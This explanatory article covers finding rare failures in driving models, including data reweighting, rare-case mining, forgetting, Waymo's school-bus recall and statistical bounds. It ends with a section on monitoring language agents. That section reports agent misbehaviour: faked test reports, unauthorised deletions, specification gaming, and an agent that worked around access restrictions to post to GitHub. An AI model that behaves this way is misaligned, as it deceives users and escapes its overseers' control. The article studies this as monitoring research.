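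A half-and-half mixture also teaches a network that the rare event is common. Suppose a child steps out from behind one in every 1,000 parked vans. Movement is visible under the van in 90% of the scenes where a child steps out, and in 10% of the others. Among 100,000 vans, there are 90 with movement and a child, and 9,990 with movement and no child. When the car's camera picks up movement, the chance of a child is 90 / 10,080, or 0.9%. In a training set where half the vans hide a child, the chance given the same movement is 90%.

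| | Movement under the van | No movement |
|---|---|---|
| True chance that a child steps out | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Chance learned from the half-and-half mixture | 90% | 10% |

If engineers treat hitting a child as 1,000 times worse than braking needlessly, the car should slow down whenever the chance of hitting a child exceeds 0.1%. It slows for about one van in ten when it uses the true figures, but for every van when it uses the distorted ones.

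Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each example's loss by its true share divided by its share of the training set. A scene with a child gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, and a scene without one gets 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2. The network then learns 0.9% again. But full reweighting also restores the average-loss objective. In Mobileye's formula, the signal returns to pT. There are half as many ordinary examples, but each counts double, so they produce about 40% more noise than before. The remaining benefit is having more varied examples of the child.

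Engineers can instead leave the training weights alone and correct the network's output afterwards:

corrected odds = network's odds × (true odds of the event / odds in the training set)

For the moving shadow, the network's odds are 9 to 1. The true odds of a child are 1 to 999 and the training odds are 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. This correction keeps the stronger training signal, but it works only if the training scenes of each kind resemble those on the road. Mined clips may not, because a search tends to find the most obvious cases. To check the result, engineers need logs that no trigger or search has filtered. In those logs, a child should step out from behind about 90 of every 10,000 vans given a 0.9% chance.

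## How much does training on mined cases improve a driving model?

Giving a rare case extra weight in training helps only if the example contains the right answer. A recording of a failure contains the car's wrong answer, so engineers have to correct that answer before the network can learn from the recording.

### Turning a failure into a lesson

If the network missed an object or put it in the wrong category, a corrected label may be enough to fix the error. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a training loop that uses failures to choose which clips to relabel. Developers add missing labels, correct wrong ones, and retrain the network on the corrected clips together with the earlier data.

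If the car detected everything and still drove badly, the network needs a better manoeuvre to imitate. A driver's takeover may not provide one, because drivers often step in late. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stopped lorry, and the driver takes over 15 metres from it. She has to brake at 3.3 m/s² to stop in time. A network that imitated the whole recording would learn to keep going until the last 15 metres and then brake hard.

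In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) move the driver's correction to an earlier moment. If she had started braking one second sooner, 25 metres from the lorry, braking at 2 m/s² would have been enough. They generate many such shifted manoeuvres, along with variations on the deployed model's plans, and train a separate model to score them. For the moments before the takeover, a candidate replaces the original training target if it scores higher. Targets for ordinary driving stay the same. In simulations of real scenes, a model trained this way succeeded more often than both the deployed model and one trained by direct imitation. But the scoring model learns partly from the takeovers, so needless ones may teach it to reject good plans.

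Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to correct them, so when the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates an alternative for the car to imitate. If a car blocked a cycle lane to let a passenger out, the alternative might be to stop at the next gap between parked cars. Waymo trains the driving model on these alternatives and runs the updated model in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. Waymo releases the software only after using its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk". It doesn't say how much this process improves the software. It also doesn't explain how it generates the alternatives, which may be the hardest step.

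The driving model can also practice on a simulated version of the failure. In what Waymo calls its inner loop, the model tries actions in the simulator and receives rewards or penalties, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Nobody has to supply the correct path, but the rewards have to reflect good driving. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, generates the camera and lidar data for such simulations. Engineers can rerun a recorded drive along a different route, change the weather, or create scenes the fleet has never recorded, such as an elephant on the road.

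Mobileye's simulator, Genario, takes a failure that Meteor has confirmed, rebuilds it as a synthetic scene, and varies the light, weather, road layout and obstacles. With five kinds of light, four kinds of weather and ten positions for the obstacle, one failure would become 200 scenes. But the scenes may share a flaw. For example, if every simulated pedestrian steps out at the same speed, the network may handle only that speed.

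Engineers have to keep some mined examples out of training and put them in the permanent test set. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the network has learned to handle the situation or memorised the clips. They also need to keep all the frames of one event in the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

### Rare or merely difficult?

Some failures won't improve with more data, even if the labels are correct, such as failing to tell whether a dark shape in fog is a cyclist or a bush. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Waymo, distinguishes difficult objects, such as a car that is almost completely hidden, from rare ones, such as a flatbed trailer in plain view.

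To measure rarity, they take the numbers that the detector computes internally for each object and estimate how common that combination of numbers is. They use a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation from the data to a standard bell curve. If x stands for the object's numbers and z for the transformed version, then

rarity = −ln p(x)

ln p(x) = ln p(z) + ln |det(dz/dx)|

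The last term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the data. If length is the only feature, and vehicles average 5 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, then z is the length minus 5 and the last term is zero. A 5-metre car has a density of 0.4 and a rarity of 0.9, while a 9-metre lorry has a density of 0.00013 and a rarity of 8.9.

The researchers tested the method on Waymo's public dataset. They trained a detector on 10% of the training scenes and treated the rest as unlabeled. Each selection method could then choose 1,268 objects, about 3% of those remaining, for people to label. Vehicles longer than 7 metres, which make up less than 4% of all vehicles, served as the rare objects.

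The table shows what each method selected and how well the retrained detector performed. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| How the objects were chosen | Share that were large vehicles | Average precision, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% | 87.3 |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% | 86.9 |
| Disagreement, clearly visible objects only | 24.6% | 88.6 |
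| Density | 30.6% | 88.2 |

Choosing cases by detector disagreement alone did slightly worse than choosing at random. Results improved once the researchers excluded objects more than 50 metres away or with few laser points on them, which suggests that the detectors had often disagreed about objects that were simply hard to see.

For large vehicles, average precision was 35.5 with random selection and 48.3 with density-based selection. Choosing the objects with the largest predicted boxes gave 49.8, but lowered the score for all vehicles to 86.5. So a simple rule can match a density model when engineers already know which rare objects they want, but with a density model they don't have to specify those objects in advance.

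Jiang and colleagues report a 31% relative gain on rare objects, with average precision on large vehicles rising from 43.6 to 57.1. To reach 57.1, they combined density with the visibility filter and used a stronger offline model to label the objects that people hadn't. The detector that scored 43.6 had no extra human labels, so some of the gain may come from the labels themselves rather than from how the researchers chose them. When they doubled the labeling budget to 6%, the detector matched one trained on human labels for the whole dataset.

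Choosing the objects that the detector got most wrong, as judged against the true labels, did not help because it favoured difficult objects. Fleet learning also starts from errors, so a company can collect thousands of clips of a real failure and find that the network can't learn much from them.

### Counting rare words

Ye, Meyer and colleagues at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, used descriptions of camera images to find rare scenes (*VLMine*, 2024). A vision-language model describes the unusual road users in each image, and a language model reduces the description to keywords. A program then counts how often each keyword occurs in the collection and ranks each scene by its least common keyword. If "bus" appears 4,000 times and "street sweeper" three times, a scene with both ranks near the top because of the street sweeper.

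The experiment used the same public dataset and the same 3% budget, but a different detector. It compared keywords with disagreement among five networks, and with a combination of the two methods that repeatedly picks examples no other example beats on both scores. These are the average precision scores:

| Objects tested | Disagreement | Keywords | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |
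| Vehicles of 8 m or longer | 27.1 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| Vehicles of 10 m or longer | 16.7 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| All pedestrians | 66.4 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
| Pedestrians up to 1.4 m tall | 15.2 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| Pedestrians up to 1.2 m tall | 10.4 | 9.6 | 11.6 |

Keywords helped a lot with long vehicles, but the score for all vehicles barely changed and the score for all pedestrians fell slightly. For the shortest pedestrians, keywords alone did no better than disagreement. The descriptions also contained errors. One described a yellow wall as a yellow truck, and another mentioned a badly parked van but omitted a fire engine.

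The table has no row for random selection, so it doesn't show how much mining helped compared with labeling a random 3% of the objects. It also doesn't show that selecting objects by keyword works better than selecting them by density, because the baseline may not be the density method. Ye and colleagues give the baseline the name Waymo used for its density method, but they describe it as an ensemble that measures uncertainty.

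Both experiments drew on a dataset of about six hours of driving, and both used size as a proxy for rarity. Neither tested driving, though a detector that finds more lorries should help a car drive.

### Rare clips against random ones

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, fine-tuned NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and tested its driving in closed-loop simulations of rare events involving complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and roadworks. They trained one version on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories and the others on the same trajectories plus rare cases.

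Some versions used synthetic data made from recordings of real rare events. A video model took the front-camera recording of each event and generated the left and right camera views. If this works well, a company could train on ordinary dashcam videos, which show only the road ahead.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random trajectories | 0.716 | 11.1% |
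| Random, plus NVIDIA's rare cases with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random, plus NVIDIA's rare cases with synthetic side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The row above, plus Waymo's rare cases with synthetic side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The random trajectories account for about 80% of the total improvement in the score, even though the test consisted entirely of rare events. Perhaps fine-tuning mainly adapted the model to the simulator and its cameras. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) offers some support for this. Its driving model has 68 million parameters, compared with Alpamayo's roughly ten billion, but outperforms Alpamayo in the same simulator after less than a day of training. The original Alpamayo may therefore have had a lot of room for easy improvement in that simulator.

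Rare cases raised the score by a further 0.048 with real side views and 0.032 with synthetic ones. But the researchers added these cases to the random trajectories instead of replacing some of them, so the models trained on rare cases also had more data and more training steps. A comparison model trained with the same number of extra random trajectories would have shown how much of the gain came from rarity.

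The difference in collisions is also less certain than it looks. Liu and colleagues say they tested 53 events, but the percentages in their results fit a total of about 18. If the total was 18, the fall from 11.1% to zero means two fewer events with a collision.

Adding Waymo's rare cases improved the model's score with uncommon vehicles from 0.717 to 0.765, but its score at complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. The two sources contained different kinds of intersection. NVIDIA's data had 671 examples in which cones, closures or unclear markings changed the usual path, against 52 in Waymo's. It also had 62 examples of a person directing traffic, and Waymo's had none. A category such as "complex intersection" is therefore too broad to guide mining. If a car fails when a police officer waves it through a red light, engineers need more examples of people directing traffic, and more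 examples of ordinary four-way intersections may not help.

### Trucks carrying trees

The largest gain comes from trucks hauling large trees, a case with almost no real data. From behind, such a truck looks like a moving hedge because the branches hide nearly all of its body. *M4World*, whose developers mostly work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, found fewer than five clips of these trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. It used a few real clips to adapt its video generator, which then produced 500 ten-second clips of such trucks in different settings.

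The developers trained one detector on 50,000 real clips and another on the same clips plus the 500 synthetic ones. The test set contained 99 labeled boxes around tree-hauling trucks. The first detector found one of them, a recall of 1.0%, and the second found 69, or 69.7%. Synthetic clips making up only 1% of the training set were enough to correct most of the misses, and average precision on regular scenes hardly changed, going from 66.7% to 66.8%.

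The test may have been too easy, though. A truck can have a separate box in every frame, so the 99 boxes may show only a few trucks. The developers don't say whether the test clips were separate from those used to adapt the generator. If the same trucks appeared in both, the detector may have learned to recognise those trucks but not tree-hauling trucks in general. They also don't report how often the new detector mistook roadside trees for a truck, which could make a car brake for no reason.

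Another useful comparison would have been a detector trained on the few real clips, repeated many times. If that had worked nearly as well, the company wouldn't have needed the generator.

### Few results from real fleets

Driving companies have published few controlled results from their own fleets. Waymo gives no figures for the improvement from its outer loop, and neither Waymo nor Mobileye has reported how much its simulated variations improve a model trained on them. Tesla gave no error rates for its bicycle-rack example. The companies may have run controlled comparisons privately.

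KE:SAI points out that NVIDIA released Alpamayo's weights but not its training recipe or its 80,000 hours of curated driving, which NVIDIA probably selected from more than a million hours. Without that data, nobody outside NVIDIA can measure what the selection contributed by training the same model on 80,000 randomly chosen hours. KE:SAI published its own recipe with a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones.

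### What a model can forget

A network uses the same weights for every case, so training it on new cases can make it worse at old ones. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe.

Forgetting earlier training is a particular risk for driving models built from general vision-language models. Companies choose these models partly because their general training covers many things that driving data rarely contains, such as geese or boats. If fine-tuning on driving erases that knowledge, it removes one of the main reasons for using such a model.

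Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, measured how much of this knowledge survives. They began with about 200,000 driving scenes from 15 sources and used language models to list what each scene contained. They then gave each element a rarity score:

rarity of an element = ln((N + α) / (n + α))

N is the total number of images, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With 200,000 images, an element that appears in 20 of them scores about 9.2, and one that appears in 50,000 scores 1.4. The researchers added up each image's scores and adjusted the total so that a crowded street didn't rank highly just because it contained many common objects. People then chose 1,000 of the roughly 2,500 highest-ranked images for the test and corrected their labels.

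Each model then had to name the important objects in every image. Another language model gave it one point for an object it clearly recognised, half a point for a vague mention and nothing for a miss. The average is the model's recall, and comparing it before and after fine-tuning gives the retention rate:

retention = recall after fine-tuning / recall before fine-tuning

The general model InternVL3-8B had a recall of 55.2%. RecogDrive-8B, a driving model built on it, had a recall of 41.3%, so it retained about three quarters of the general model's recall. This was the highest retention among the nine published driving models for which the researchers calculated it, and the lowest was about 30%. In one scene, RecogDrive-8B missed kerbs and rocks that InternVL3-8B had recognised, and planned an unsafe path.

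The researchers also fine-tuned one small general model, Qwen2.5VL-3B, in several ways:

| Version | Recall of important objects | Retention | Score on traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
| All weights retrained | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Driving Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model can still forget, because the additional weights change what it produces. Here LoRA preserved no more than full retraining did, and the model got worse at answering traffic questions. Across six general models, retention after LoRA ranged from 43% to 71%.

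The Driving Expert Adapter, the researchers' own method, also leaves the original weights unchanged. It trains several small LoRA modules for different driving conditions, and another network sets how much each one is used in a given scene. With these modules alone, the model kept 74.4% of its original recall. Adding learned prompts, selected to fit each question, raised that to 79.0%.

Mao and colleagues conclude that varied training data also reduces forgetting, but their evidence is mixed. With their adapter, Qwen2.5VL-3B kept 79.0% after training on their 15-source dataset and 76.0% after training on the eight-source dataset used for another model, ImpromptuVLA. With full retraining, however, the published ImpromptuVLA kept 68.4%, while the version trained on the more varied data kept 64.3%. Differences in the training procedure may explain the reversal.

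The test measures what models write, which may differ from how they would drive. Fine-tuning on short answers about traffic could teach a model to mention fewer objects even if it still recognises them. The experiments also involved retraining on a lot of driving data, which is a much bigger change than adding a few hundred mined clips to the training data of a model that already drives. The tree-truck experiment suggests that a small addition can do little harm, but its regular test scenes would probably not show a loss on other rare objects. The permanent test set could show such a loss, but only for the failures it contains.

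The usual protection is to keep old examples in the training mix, as *DriveFoundry* does. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, also uses the old model as a teacher. For some of the recorded human driving in each training batch, the new network has to reproduce the plan of the version already in use. The developers also keep its other outputs close to the old ones, because other software in the system relies on the network's estimate of the vehicle ahead. However, the old model's plans include its mistakes. Engineers can leave out the failures they know about, but the new model will learn to repeat any they haven't noticed.

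## How can anyone tell that a rare driving failure has been fixed?

A permanent test set can show that a new model handles the failures already in it, but not how often the same kind of failure still happens on the road. Finding that out takes a long time when the failure is rare. Waymo has had this problem with school buses. In the autumn of 2025, its robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing and the stop signs on their sides swung out. American drivers generally have to stop for these buses because children may be crossing. Waymo changed the software, but the incidents continued.

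### From a video to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. NHTSA wrote that the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo said that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. That could explain why the car set off, but its route then took it past the extended stop arm.

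NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after seeing media coverage of the incident. It had a report of only one case, but thought there had probably been earlier ones because Waymo's cars drive so many miles.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had better evidence. It had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 20 November 2025, the district wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*). In one, a robotaxi drove on moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

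The district complained that five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo had written that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because Waymo was still installing it across the fleet until 17 November, and the last of them happened on 14 November. An incident on 1 December is stronger evidence, because it came after the installation had finished. The district's police chief told FOX Business, in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, that the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute when a Waymo passed it.

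The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall, which is a formal notice of a safety defect, covering 3,067 vehicles. No car had to go to a workshop because Waymo had already installed the update.

### The cause Waymo gave

Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking certain vehicles, including buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this feature went wrong. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. A later update made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting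 out of its way.

A test set that included stopped school buses could have caught the change before release, but only if each test ran until the bus was ready to leave. The new software would have passed a test that ended a few seconds after the car stopped.

Waymo's explanation may not cover every incident. The company linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's 19 violations cover a longer period, from 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Any that happened before 22 September, Waymo's date for the first known event, would fall outside its explanation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, objects that many of the videos don't show the car stopping or even slowing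 down. Waymo's explanation, in which the car stops and then drives on, can't apply to a car that never stopped for the bus. Koopman doesn't say how many videos are like this.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

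The November update could have worked exactly as Waymo intended and still not prevented this incident. Engineers treat a bad prediction and a wrong answer from a remote assistant as separate faults, but both expose the children at the bus stop to the same failure, so any measure of whether Waymo has fixed it should count both.

### Incidents after the fix

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars and recorded data for four hours. The district's transportation director said that "another two or three violations" followed. By mid-January Austin's total had reached 24, five more than in November.

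The violations may have become less frequent. If holidays left about six weeks of school between the end of the rollout and mid-January, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced nine. But if violations occur independently, there is a 12% chance of seeing five or fewer even with no improvement.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. It wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not published the number of incidents. If its list includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, at least 20 must have happened after the update.

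A recall query does not establish that the remedy failed. Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny, which quotes the statement in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), could not check it. Confirming it would take citation records from every city where Waymo operates. Even if the statement is true, the lack of citations may not mean the problem is fixed, because schools were closed for part of that time and a car that passes a bus without a camera may never get a citation. The statement also implies that citations continued until about March, four months after the update.

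### A good average and a repeatable failure

Waymo often answers such criticism with its crash record. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, gives the company's figures for more than 170 million driverless miles through December 2025. Compared with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes on three measures: crashes with an airbag deployment, with any injury, and with a serious injury or worse. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

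These figures can be right even if the cars regularly pass school buses illegally, because doing so rarely ends in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions related to the behaviour in its recall. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, a fleet that made two a week would injure a child about once in ten years. If Waymo had 170 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1,000, the reduction would be 83%. One more crash, at a school bus, would change it to 82.9%.

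The crash record therefore provides almost no evidence about school buses, and the school-bus incidents don't contradict it. These incidents are an example of what Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call a reproducible failure.

People disagree about whether average safety or behavior in specific situations should decide whether the cars may drive. Koopman argues that in any specific situation a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The argument for judging by the average is that a driver who causes far fewer injuries overall does more good than harm, even with an odd weakness. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the robotaxi, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year.

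Koopman replies that Waymo didn't have to choose. It could have kept its cars away from school buses until it had solved the problem, for instance by avoiding known stops at the scheduled times. This is a strong reply, because very little of Waymo's safety record depends on driving near stopped school buses. The district's broader request would have taken the robotaxis off the road for about eight hours every school day, and some of their passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead.

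### How many miles without an incident are enough?

Suppose that after an update no car passes a school bus for a week. The update may have worked, or the fleet may have been lucky. If each of n exposures, such as miles, independently carries a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. So with no failures in n exposures,

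95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It applies to any rare event, including misbehaviour by a language model.

Waymo's figures give a rough starting rate for the buses. Its 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, during which the fleet drove some 14 million miles, so there was a little less than one citation per million miles. To show that a rate of one per million miles has fallen tenfold, Waymo would need an upper bound of one per ten million:

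n = 3 × 10 million = 30 million miles

That takes 15 incident-free weeks at two million miles a week, or seven and a half at the four million a week that Waymo reached by March 2026.

Waymo filed its recall 23 days after it finished installing the update, when the fleet had driven about 6.6 million more miles. Even no incidents over that distance would have shown only that the rate had fallen to 0.45 per million miles, about half the earlier rate, and there was an incident on 1 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo nevertheless said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers in this situation. Waymo may have based this on simulations or its own logs, but the recall report contains no rates for its cars or human drivers.

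A single incident makes the wait longer without proving that the fix failed:

| Incidents since the update | Miles needed to show a rate below one per ten million | Weeks at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 15 |
| 1 | 47 million | 24 |
| 2 | 63 million | 31 |

A good fix can easily fail the 30-million-mile test. If the update cut the failure rate to exactly a tenth, the fleet would still average three incidents over that distance, with only a 5% chance of none. Even if the update cut the rate to a hundredth, there would be a 26% chance of at least one incident. To have a good chance of passing, a company has to get the failure rate well below the one it is trying to prove.

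The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Waymo's August and November releases were only 11 weeks apart, less than the 15 weeks needed, and the August release showed that a change elsewhere in the software can cause a failure. Koopman similarly points out that Waymo's cars drove most of their 100 million miles with earlier versions of the software.

The 3/n bound also assumes that observers notice every incident. If they catch only a share r, the bound becomes 3 / (rn). If they miss half, Waymo would need 60 million miles. The share of illegal school bus passes that lead to citations is unknown, so eight months without a citation doesn't give an upper limit on how often Waymo's cars illegally pass school buses.

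### Counting buses instead of miles

Robotaxis drive most of their miles without encountering a school bus. A fleet could drive 30 million miles in July without meeting one picking up children, and the rule of three would still indicate a tenfold improvement. If Waymo doubled its mileage by adding night and freeway trips, incidents per mile would halve even though the cars behaved exactly as before.

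A better denominator is the number of times a car meets a stopped school bus and has to wait for it. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to provide a similar count, the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). If the number was 3,000 when the fleet drove two million miles a week, a rate of one incident per million miles would mean two incidents a week, or one in every 1,500 encounters. To show that the rate had fallen tenfold, the fleet would need 45,000 encounters without an incident. That would again take 15 weeks, but only weeks when school is in session would count.

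Unlike miles, encounters can also be staged, but it takes a great many to show that a rare failure has been fixed. Suppose each of the two cars had met a bus once a minute during the four hours in the Austin parking lot, for a total of 480 encounters. Software that failed once in 1,500 encounters would have had a 73% chance of getting through the session without a mistake, so a clean session could not have shown that the problem was gone. Waymo described the session as data collection, and it could be useful for that, since the buses came from several manufacturers and had different lights.

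Encounters also vary in difficulty. The Atlanta car came from a side street, where the bus can hide the stop arm. If one encounter in 100 is like that, a clean record of 45,000 encounters includes only 450 of them, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on their failure rate of one in 150. The company would need separate counts for side streets, oncoming traffic and cars behind the bus. It would also need different streets and buses, because meeting the same bus at the same corner every morning is closer to repeating one test than to running many.

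The choice of denominator can change or even reverse a comparison with human drivers. Koopman divides Waymo's 24 violations in Austin by its roughly 200 cars there and gets 12%, against about 1% for the city's other cars. But a robotaxi may drive four times as far in a week as a private car, which would reduce the gap from twelvefold to threefold. The gap would shrink further if robotaxis meet more school buses per mile because they spend the day in dense neighbourhoods, and widen if they do much of their driving at night. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers has the same weakness until the company publishes how many school buses its cars encounter.

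NHTSA's "majority" is also based on a count of incidents that is not adjusted for mileage, and its meaning depends on when the list of incidents ends. The next table uses invented incident counts, 20 before the update and 25 after it, with approximate mileage.

| Period | Miles | Incidents (invented) | Incidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September to 17 November 2025 | 18 million | 20 | 1.1 |
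| After the update, if the list ends in mid-January 2026 | 16 million | 25 | 1.6 |
| After the update, if the list ends in November 2026 | 200 million | 25 | 0.13 |

If the list ends in January, the cars got worse after the update, but if it runs to November, the incident rate fell by almost 90%. The later count may also be higher because more people were watching for Waymos near school buses once the story was in the news. Either way, most of the incidents came after the update, so it didn't eliminate the failure.

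### Failures that outsiders report first

The public learned about the cars' failures around school buses from outsiders. A video prompted the federal inquiry, and the cameras on Austin's buses supplied most of the documented cases. Waymo wrote that its own field monitoring identified an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but Waymo didn't say whether it was the same event. The company also wrote that its engineers looked into a rising rate of such events in October.

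Koopman believes that Waymo acted only under public pressure. The dates don't show whether this is true, because the engineers' investigation and the federal inquiry took place in the same month. NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident, and the answers would be much better evidence. If most of the reports came from school districts, then Waymo's monitoring, including the Critic, was missing a failure that bus cameras could catch.

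Bus cameras are a valuable check because they don't depend on Waymo's software. If the software mistakes a school bus for an ordinary one, the log may record a normal overtaking manoeuvre, and a search of the logs for school buses will miss it. The bus's camera will still record the car. Waymo could compare the district's videos with its own list of incidents, as it could with rider reports, to estimate how many its monitoring misses in Austin. In cities where buses have no cameras, a similar number of violations might produce hardly any reports.

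Most rare failures have no such observer. School districts have a reason to film cars that pass their buses, and they can fine the owners, but nobody has put cameras on every flooded street or every lorry with an unusual load.

### Closed freeways

Waymo's cars have also entered closed parts of freeways again after a recall. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because the software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall, for cars that enter a closed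 lane and keep going. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy.

The two recalls may have different causes, as the school-bus incidents did. A car can miss the sign that closes a ramp, or it can recognise a row of cones but misjudge which side is open.

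Waymo responded to the freeway problem by stopping operations where the cars were failing, which is closer to what Koopman had recommended for school buses. This protects road workers immediately, whatever the cause turns out to be. But Waymo now can't collect driverless miles on freeways to test the fix, so the evidence for going back will have to come from simulation, closed courses and cars with a human at the wheel.

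## How is rare misbehavior found among language agents in use?

A language agent's failures are harder to see than a robotaxi's. When a school bus camera records a robotaxi driving past the bus's extended stop sign, hardly anyone who watches the video will dispute what happened. But if a coding agent tells its user that all the tests passed, the message looks the same whether or not the agent ran them. To check, someone has to open the trajectory and look for the test command, and a large developer's agents produce far more trajectories than people can read.

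### What counts as misbehavior

An agent misbehaves when it does something it has no permission to do or gives a false account of its work. Trying to fix a bug and failing is only a mistake. Misbehavior includes deleting a folder that the user wanted to keep, reporting a test result without running the test, and telling a user that an answer came from a database when the search returned only an error.

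Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, built a test from 3,010 examples of good and bad behavior in three categories:

| Category | Example of misbehavior | Examples | How the researchers decided what was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | Writing insecure code | 1,172 | Existing datasets paired a good and a bad answer to the same request |
| Sycophancy and bias | Giving a wrong answer because the prompt hinted at it | 962 | The same model answered correctly without the hint |
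| Specification gaming | Inventing citations to satisfy a grader | 876 | Two experts independently agreed |

Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how a task is checked instead of doing the task. It is the hardest category to label because a reviewer who finds a useless solution often can't tell whether the model was gaming the check or wasn't capable enough. Yang and colleagues therefore kept only the cases on which both experts agreed. This makes the test fairer, but it leaves out the doubtful cases that would take up much of a reviewer's time in practice.

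### Why reviewers disagree

A reviewer can tell whether a car ran a red light from the color of the light and the position of the car. Whether an agent misbehaved depends on what the user allowed, which the user may never have spelled out. If someone asks an agent to tidy up a project and the agent deletes the old log files, reviewers may disagree about whether the request covered the deletion.

Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that the company had told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The rules of the public contest it was working on called for results on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the agent followed those. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked outside access, which makes this easy to call misbehavior. If the agent had already had access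 to GitHub, some reviewers might have called the post a misunderstanding.

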